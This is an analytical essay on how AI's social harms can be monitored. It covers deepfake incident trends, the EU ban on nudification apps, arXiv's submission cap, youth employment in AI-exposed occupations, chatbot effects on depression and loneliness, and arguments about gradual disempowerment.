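Researchers can test how AI affects skills by giving it to some people and not others. They can't do this with faked videos or junk papers, which reach everybody, so they rely on records of what went wrong. Those records leave little doubt that the problems have grown, but they show much less clearly whether anyone has them under control.

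### Six phases borrowed from disease control

Public health agencies had a similar difficulty during the COVID-19 pandemic. Case counts were late and incomplete, so governments sorted outbreaks into phases such as acceleration, peak and decline, and matched their response to the phase. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six phases for AI incidents.

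| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare | Incidents are sporadic |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents hold steady at a high rate, and countermeasures have made little difference |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but countermeasures keep them fewer and less severe |
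| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor for the amount of use |

The "endemic and mitigated" phase is close to adaptation, while "endemic and unmitigated" is close to absorbed damage. The phases don't show whether people have come to accept the harm.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. Raw counts also reflect exposure and reporting habits, so Abraham and colleagues adjust them in three steps.

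The researchers first corrected for delay, since an incident can take months to reach the database. If the database usually has a third of a month's incidents by the end of that month, and it has three so far, the corrected count is nine. About 98% of incidents since 2021 involving deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of a person's face or voice, appeared within four months, so the researchers corrected only the last four months. They never multiplied a count by more than five.

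Next they adjust for exposure, using miles driven for driverless cars. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so for those they use the stars (a kind of bookmark) that GitHub users have given to eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, halving a star's weight every 24 months. A star shows that someone was interested in a tool, not that they used it, and the index leaves out commercial services.

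The last adjustment is for media attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". A typical rise in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the margin of error included no effect.

A statistical model then predicts how many incidents each month should have had, and the researchers compare the prediction with the record:

excess risk = ln(incidents recorded) − ln(incidents expected)

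A month with 12 incidents when the model expected 8 has an excess of about 0.41.

### One deepfake record, several labels

The record includes 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. An algorithm that searches for lasting shifts in an average found the main shift in March 2022. Excess risk was below average for the five years before that shift and about 0.43 standard deviations above average for the 43 months after it.

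Abraham and colleagues still found the rise when they changed their assumptions, but its date is less certain. The break moved to February 2022 when they weighted stars differently, and to September 2021 in one check. They link the March date to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their list of tools they credit Roop with an explosion in 2023, and raw counts stayed near zero until that year.

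Abraham and colleagues use fixed rules to assign a phase based on the level and direction of risk. In their six-phase scheme, steady or falling risk is "endemic and mitigated" if it is between 0.14 and 0.54 standard deviations above average, and "endemic and unmitigated" if it is higher. Risk over the 43 months averaged 0.43 and trended slightly downwards, so the period counts as "mitigated" under this scheme. In their main results, however, they call it "unmitigated", using a simpler scheme that applies this label to any raised level short of an outbreak. They justify this on the grounds that nobody has shown that an outside intervention lastingly lowered deepfake risk.

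The same numbers therefore fit either label. "Mitigated" has a weak basis, because the rule applies it to a moderate level of risk whether or not any countermeasure exists. But "unmitigated" is also too strong. The researchers reviewed 22 laws, platform policies, standards and international declarations, which would not show whether families and banks had started calling back before sending money. "Unknown" would describe the evidence better. Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, left deepfake scams unclassified.

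The labels also depend on how finely the algorithm divides the record.

| Version of the analysis | Period | Incidents a month | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few breaks, three phases | March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| Few breaks, six phases | March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic and mitigated |
| More breaks, six phases | January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | Endemic and unmitigated |
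| More breaks, six phases | February to September 2025 | 13.2 | Rare and mitigated |

The months with the most deepfake incidents on record thus count as "rare and mitigated" because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the star index had just grown faster than the incidents.

Their model has another weakness that they don't discuss. It bases the expected number of incidents on the tools, the searches and a curve over time that bends upwards, so excess risk measures departures from a rising trend. A harm that grew exactly along the curve for ten years would show no excess, which means the statistic has a shifting baseline. For the same reason, the slight downward slope after March 2022 doesn't show that deepfakes were doing less harm for a given amount of use.

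The evidence about what works is even weaker. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after each of the 22 measures. They found a large fall in incidents after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but no clear effect from the EU's AI Act or the declaration governments signed at Bletchley in 2023. They conclude that rules work where a platform can enforce them, and fail against anonymous people running copied software. This is plausible, but around 2020 the database recorded only one deepfake incident every three to five months, so a typical three-month window would have held one incident or none.

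The choice of label matters because labels spread quickly. In early 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale".

### Checking the method against driverless cars

In California, researchers have a rare chance to check a press-based record against mandatory reports. Companies that test driverless cars there must report collisions to the state within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues applied their phase rules separately to the press-based incidents and the collision reports, then counted how often the resulting phases matched.

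They agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The press record can even show risk rising while collisions fall. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The state's reports had shown six to eight Cruise collisions a month, and that number fell to almost none. But driverless-car risk rose in the press-based record because journalists were writing about Cruise.

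The two records could disagree even if both were good, because the state lists every collision in California, however small, while the database includes incidents elsewhere and some that weren't collisions. But someone judging whether driverless cars were under control would have used the press record, and would have done barely better than by guessing.

Abraham and colleagues respond that people who know an industry should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. They tried this and identified Cruise's arrival and departure from the press reports alone. They already had the official record, though, so a fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen it. Nobody can run this check for deepfakes, since no government requires anyone to report them.

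### Better detection or more distrust

The database can't show whether people have become better at spotting fakes, because it contains only fakes that somebody exposed. If fakes become more convincing, fewer of them may get into it.

If fewer people were fooled by fakes, people might have become better at spotting them, or they might just doubt everything they see. To tell which, researchers would need to show people genuine clips as well as fakes. For example, they could test a group in 2024 and again in 2028, with half the clips fake each time.

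| | 2024 | 2028, if people detect better | 2028, if people only distrust more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes they doubt | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Genuine clips they doubt | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Clips they judge correctly | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A test that used only fakes would show the same improvement in both versions of 2028. Psychologists separate them with a measure called d′:

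d′ = z(share of fakes doubted) − z(share of genuine clips doubted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If people only become more suspicious, both terms rise by the same amount and d′ does not change.

Most clips outside a laboratory are genuine, so general distrust leads people to wrongly doubt more of them. If 50 of every 1,000 clips are fake, the more distrustful group catches 10 more fakes than it did in 2024 and wrongly doubts 190 more genuine clips. A bank might accept that trade, since it can resolve a wrong doubt with one phone call. A court or a newspaper might not, because some people need their genuine evidence to be believed.

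Fakes also improve, so a set of clips from 2024 would become too easy to spot. Researchers would have to keep the old clips and add current fakes every year to separate changes in people's ability to spot fakes from changes in the fakes themselves.

### What the EU's ban on "nudification" changes

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids selling, deploying or using a system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its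 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban that EU institutions agreed in May covers both apps built to undress people in images and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). In *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the law firm Paul Weiss interprets the prohibition as extending to providers of general-purpose AI. The meaning of "reasonable" is still unsettled because the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

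The ban gives regulators identifiable companies to fine, which Abraham and colleagues found missing for deepfakes in general. They recommend acting at points such as cloud computing, model access and software hosting. The ban will do much less about someone who runs their own copy of an open-source tool at home, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The ban could prevent a lot of harm if most abusive images come from people who would not bother without an easy app, but it will prevent less if they come mainly from determined users.

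The number of reports won't show which is true, because victims who learn that the law protects them may report more even as the images become rarer. Surveys could help, but only if there is a figure from before the ban to compare them with.

On the same day, a grace period ended for a different duty. Jarovsky explains that companies whose generative AI systems were on the EU market before August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read. These marks could help people detect fakes without making them doubt everything. But people will still make fakes with tools that don't add marks, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a clip is genuine.

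### Junk papers and the people who filter them

arXiv is a website where scientists post papers before other scientists have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. These figures come from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the site's announcement of a new limit. Since 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once.

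Some of the growth is real science that AI has sped up, and arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it. But the site reports more thin papers, more studies cut into several articles and more dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

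The limit shifts part of that burden onto authors who did nothing wrong. A researcher who finishes three papers in a month must hold one back. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up one of the author's two places. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to whoever submits the paper and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, which someone working alone can't do. Avasthi's main complaint is that the number of papers entering the scientific record will now depend on how much time volunteers have instead of how much science people do. She is right about the effect, but without moderators, readers would have to do the screening, and they have even less time for it.

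Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% from September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit on submissions per author didn't stop the growth, but the total is a poor test of whether it worked. Suppose 39,000 people submit one paper each and 100 people submit 30 each. A limit of two would remove 2,800 papers, or about 7% of the total, and ordinary growth would replace them within three months. Moderators would still be spared the excess papers from those 100 people. A better test is how long an ordinary paper waits, provided that moderators check it as carefully as before.

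That condition matters because tired moderators can shorten a queue by looking less closely. arXiv could check for this by slipping the same kinds of fabricated paper into the queue each year and recording how many get through. CERN Courier (2026) reports that rejections have risen and that the number of papers held for review has risen faster. Either worse submissions or stricter moderators would produce that pattern, so the current figures don't settle the question.

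Fabricated references can be measured more consistently, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't. According to the website ChatAI, Columbia University researchers examined 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study in The Lancet. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited something that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Because these are rates per paper, growth in the number of papers can't explain the tenfold rise. By this measure, the filters in biomedical publishing were not keeping up with fabricated references. The measure will become less useful, though, because authors can use software to remove false references without improving the rest of the paper.

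Whether the submission limit is adaptation depends on what follows it. Boboris calls it a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its tools. SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, has already ended a stopgap of its own. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, and used the time to write a policy. arXiv has instead kept adding restrictions. In the year before the limit, it stopped accepting some review and opinion articles, required new authors to find an established one to vouch for them, and began suspending people for a year if they submitted unchecked AI output. Its scientific director told CERN Courier that detection tools are useful only for a short time because AI changes and authors react. Rationing protects the volunteers, who would be hard to replace, but it doesn't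 increase the number of papers they can check.

### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

Software maintainers have a similar queue. The AI company Anthropic publishes a list of security flaws that its models have found in other people's programs. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That puts the share fixed at about 4%, though the true figure is probably higher, since many reports are recent and the list may be missing some repairs.

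Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. That steady share is less reassuring than it seems, because the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. If AI were mostly turning up trivial flaws that no attacker would want, the share should have fallen.

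Those 1,400 flaws may still do less damage than the 700 did. A flaw in a program that runs on every office computer matters far more than one in a program with a hundred users, but both count equally in the percentage. Most of these flaws also existed before AI found them, many of them for years, and each one that a maintainer repairs is one fewer for attackers to discover.

The danger is the delay between finding a flaw and repairing it, because attackers can search with AI too. A long list of unrepaired flaws is tolerable if the serious ones are repaired quickly. If the typical serious flaw is repaired after 20 days one year and 60 days the next, maintainers are falling behind, even if attackers still exploit only 1.4% of all flaws.

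## What do jobs and mental health show so far?

Steady overall employment can hide losses for some workers. The United States has seen no general collapse in jobs since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but firms have cut back on hiring young people in some occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this cutback AI caused, partly because they measure it from different starting years.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

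Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which here means how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Their headline figure combines the two:

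shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Total employment at the same firms grew by about 6%, but even a large loss among beginners would barely change such a total. In a similar ADP sample described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the total. If about 57% of them work in the exposed groups, an 11% fall among those young workers would reduce total employment by less than half a percent.

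The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as patterns that AI may or may not have caused, and two of their checks weaken the case that it did. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. In one check, the difference shrinks to 9 points after accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. If the pandemic damaged the education or prospects of new graduates, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be replacing what graduates learn from courses and textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

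The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll records. The economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), finds that the two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. Part of the difference comes from recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. ADP's customers also include more large firms than the economy as a whole, so 19% may be a poor estimate for the country.

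### Which year to count from

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly claims for unemployment insurance to measure unemployment risk. People in occupations exposed to AI, such as computing and office work, usually have a much lower risk of unemployment than people in construction. That advantage grew during the pandemic, when they could work from home, and began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. After the launch, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off.

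The verdict on exposed workers depends on the starting point, and more so for unemployment than for young people's jobs.

| Counting from | Young people's jobs in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed (to June 2026) | Unemployment risk in exposed occupations (to October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | About 17 points lower | About the same |
| Their best moment in the pandemic years | About 30 points lower (from mid-2020) | Clearly higher (from early 2022) |
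| ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | About 18 points lower | Roughly steady |

Unemployment risk has risen sharply since early 2022, but only back to about its 2019 level. Employment among young people has fallen whichever starting year is used, though the size of the drop depends on the year.

The two records also cover different people. Graduates who have not yet been hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the claims would miss a drop in hiring among them. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT. Recent graduates were entering fewer highly paid jobs too, which suggests a problem wider than AI.

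They suspect other causes that hit the same occupations, including higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. When they allowed for exposed occupations responding differently to interest rates, the apparent effect of ChatGPT's launch on unemployment risk disappeared. But interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, just as AI was spreading, so the two effects are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for interest rates, and their estimate hardly changed, although they admit that their measure may not fully capture how interest rates affect office jobs.

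The payroll records up to mid-2026 help more. If the loss were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped once jobs exposed to AI had fallen back to their pre-boom position, which happened by late 2022. It continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. The decline began before ChatGPT's release, so something else started it, but AI could still have added to it since. AI systems improved gradually, so they could widen a gap year by year without a sudden break in November 2022.

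A lasting change other than AI could have had the same effect. Remote work is the leading candidate, because firms may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see. One study summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. The payroll economists repeated that analysis on their own data and found that exposure to AI still mattered.

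### France and Canada

In October 2026, *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported a pattern close to the American one. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the office jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate, so remote work is as hard to rule out as a cause of the fall in hiring in France as it is in the United States.

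Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures from jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs that AI might replace, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason that young Canadians struggled to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs that AI might replace.

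The starting year matters here too. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, a drop of about a quarter. But the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and measured from then, the drop is more than 60%. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

The Canadian result weighs against the American one but doesn't directly contradict it, because the Canadian age group is much wider and includes teenagers looking for work in shops and restaurants. Weak hiring there, perhaps because of American tariffs or rapid population growth, would pull down the rate in low-exposure jobs and make exposed jobs look better by comparison. A loss limited to 22- to 25-year-old office workers might not show up in an average for this wider group. Canada may also have had no such loss.

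Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't have so far not settled whether AI reduces junior employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites an American study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to others. Researchers in Denmark found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Equitable Growth's *Tracking new research on artificial intelligence and its impact* describes research at the University of Maryland in which firms that invested in AI hired more juniors. These comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that was already growing may be more willing to buy it. A firm may also stop hiring before it uses any AI because it expects AI to do the work in two years.

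Firms' own explanations for job cuts aren't conclusive either. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

### What a steady total can hide

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by replacing only some of the people who retire or resign. This harms the people it would otherwise have hired, who have no rejection to complain about because the jobs were never advertised.

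This could still be a fairly smooth adjustment. Young people may find equally good work elsewhere, and the profession may need fewer experienced people if AI does part of the work. Or the profession may be losing the jobs in which people learn it. These two situations can look the same for years. Suppose a profession hires 50 beginners a year, each of whom needs five years to become experienced and then works for another 20. One year, firms cut hiring to 40 beginners a year and keep it there.

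| Years after the cut | Beginners | Experienced workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| 25 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

After five years the total has fallen by only 4%, and the number of experienced workers has not changed. ChatGPT has been public for four years, so even if hiring fell as soon as it appeared, we could learn almost nothing yet from the number of experienced workers.

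Whether 800 experienced workers are too few depends on how much of the work AI does by then. If firms get the work done and fill vacancies easily, the profession has adapted. If experienced workers are becoming scarce and vacancies for them stay open for months, the profession has probably lost the entry-level jobs that train them. Rising pay would be weaker evidence of a shortage, because AI can also raise experienced workers' pay by making them more productive. A firm may also not find out how much it needed these workers until the AI fails, just as people may not notice until then which skills they have lost by working with it.

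Researchers could also follow the people firms did not hire, and check whether the graduates of 2023 have the same earnings and skilled jobs at 30 as earlier graduates did. If they have caught up by another route, missing those first jobs did them little lasting harm. But they may still be in work that needs no degree, even if total employment is high.

Such comparisons need to follow every group for the same length of time. Frank and colleagues at first found that 2023 and 2024 graduates who entered exposed jobs took longer to find work than their classmates, a reversal of the usual pattern. But they had tracked these graduates for less time than earlier ones. When they counted only first jobs that started within 12 months, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster than their classmates.

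### AI use and depression

Mental health has no equivalent of payroll records, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used three waves of a survey of American adults, taken between June 2024 and January 2025, to imitate a trial that would assign people to use AI or avoid it. They compared depression at follow-up between people who used generative AI several times a week or more and people who used it less, after weighting the answers to make the groups comparable at the start.

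The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms that is scored from 0 to 27. Doctors usually take a change of about five points seriously. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The study found no sign that frequent use made people more depressed on average, and its results make a large average effect in either direction unlikely.

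The main weakness is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first wave, about one in six, returned for follow-up. Weighting can correct for recorded differences, such as age or earlier depression, but not for people dropping out because they had since become much worse. The follow-up also came within about six months, and the survey counted AI use at work, at school and in private life together, so someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets counted the same as someone who talks to one every night.

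An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of frequent users became 10 points worse and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, well inside the margin of error. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups that responded differently and found none, but say they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people. A sample of 3,109 people would include only about five at risk, based on the rate of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI reported among its weekly users.

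A chatbot built for treatment can reduce depression. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use a therapy chatbot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it, a large difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. Part of this difference may come from attention and hope, since the people on the waiting list received nothing. Researchers also supervised the conversations, and few people who confide in an ordinary chatbot have such supervision.

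### Lonely people and their chatbots

Surveys that find more loneliness among heavy chatbot users can't show that chatbots caused it, because lonely people have more reason to talk to one. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that half of them talk to a chatbot every day, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, 100 of the 180 users would be lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). If the chatbot had instead ended the loneliness of a quarter of the lonely users, 42% of users would still be lonely, so a chatbot that helped would look harmful.

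Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers assign what each person uses. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the relief recurred over a week of daily use. This is good evidence of short-term comfort, but a week is too short to show how AI companions affect friendships.

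Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) ran a longer trial, in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The trial is therefore evidence against large effects over three weeks, good or bad, but it could easily have missed a small effect that would matter across millions of users.

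The largest of these trials had no comparison group without a chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and varied what they talked about. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Talking about personal matters left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did.

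Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and spent less time with other people. This is the finding most often taken as proof of harm. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and largely let participants decide how long to use it, so reverse causation could explain this result as well as it explains the surveys. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour a day and others to ten minutes or none, which raises an ethical problem if they suspect that an hour does harm.

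### Comfort and company

A chatbot can comfort someone now and still leave them with fewer friends in two years. Suppose Mara moves to a new city and talks to a chatbot most evenings. She feels better after each conversation, so a survey of her mood would show a benefit. But she also stops going to a weekly choir. A year later, she rates her loneliness the same as when she arrived, perhaps because the chatbot makes up for the choir or because she has come to expect less company.

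Her loneliness score can't show which of these explanations is right. Researchers would also need to record how many hours she spends with other people, how many people she could call in an emergency, and how she feels after a few weeks without the chatbot. If she has made friends in the meantime, her hours with other people will have risen, and the chatbot may have helped her through a difficult period. If those hours have fallen and she feels much worse without it, the chatbot may have comforted her but weakened her friendships.

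The same measures would also identify people whom a chatbot helps without hidden harm. A housebound man with no visitors isn't giving up a choir to talk to a chatbot, so an hour of conversation with it may simply benefit him.

Mara's choir has lost something too. If many people stay at home with chatbots, even those who never use one will have fewer people to meet, just as students without TikTok accounts can be worse off because others have them. A trial that assigns chatbots to scattered individuals changes too few people in any one place to detect this, so it could find no harm to users even if a town was slowly becoming lonelier.

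## What would monitoring need so that its baseline does not drift?

If a town slowly grew lonelier, the change would show up only in records kept the same way for years, starting before it began. Such records are expensive, and governments already collect statistics on jobs, health and schools. Whether AI also needs its own monitoring depends partly on how well societies will correct its harms as they appear.

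### Will society correct the harm by itself?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect societies to adjust to AI much as they adjusted to electricity and the internet. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and using those products. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades because those effects depend on people and firms changing how they work, which leaves institutions time to respond. They want governments to build resilience, and warn that drastic controls aimed at superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

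In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) do not use "normal" to mean harmless. They point out that AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. They conclude that policymakers must react quickly to effects nobody can foresee, and admit that they should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes.

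Their argument depends on adoption staying slow. Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that among business customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, the share paying for AI rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026. Buying a subscription is much easier than reorganising a firm, so this doesn't refute them. But AI agents can now do some of the reorganising, which could shorten the slow stage their argument relies on. Resilience also requires somebody to notice the harm, and even a government that plans to react quickly will not react to a loss that people have come to accept.

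Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that the usual corrections will keep working. They observe that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also have to look after people because they depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%. If AI takes over most of the work, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

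Kulveit and colleagues add that people's loss of influence in one area spreads to others, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more. Firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. At the end of this process, people can no longer steer the systems they live under, and may struggle to get even food and energy.

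The important stage for monitoring comes earlier, in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People may grow richer while crime falls and public services improve, yet have less and less say in what happens, and ordinary statistics would show this as a success.

The argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly every role, including those where customers or voters prefer a person. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and changed their course. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and argue that AI would weaken them. But opposition could come early, while workers and voters still have leverage.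 That depends on whether people notice that they are losing influence while their incomes are rising.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks until a modest one sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into household devices. A cyberattack then blacks out three continents. Markets crash, and governments can't restore order because nobody believes what they hear.

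The scenario shows how its parts could combine, but not that they are likely to. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that recovery would be impossible.

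She replies to the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, because it directs attention to critical thresholds and early warning signals. Monitors would then know what to look for, but not whether they could find it, and she lists how to identify such signals among the open questions. Studies of beehives and stock markets have so far produced no reliable general warning signal.

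These writers disagree about the danger, but they all have reasons to want monitoring, and one measurement might help to decide between their views. A regulator could document, say, 50 AI harms a year and record how many had an effective remedy within two years. If societies are adjusting normally, that share should hold steady or rise as AI spreads. If human influence is fading, the share should fall, soonest where AI has replaced the most staff. It could also fall because regulators had fixed the easy problems first, so the regulator would need to compare harms of similar difficulty.

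Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves human interests. A high share of AI decisions would also be ambiguous, since someone who lets an AI system book her trains still chooses where to go.

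### What existing records leave out

Mengesha and colleagues find that collections of AI incidents, which draw mostly on the news, contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Journalists need an event to report, but a pupil's failure to learn how to build an argument doesn't happen on a particular date. Harms also stop being news once they become common. For harms that are very common, or too private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

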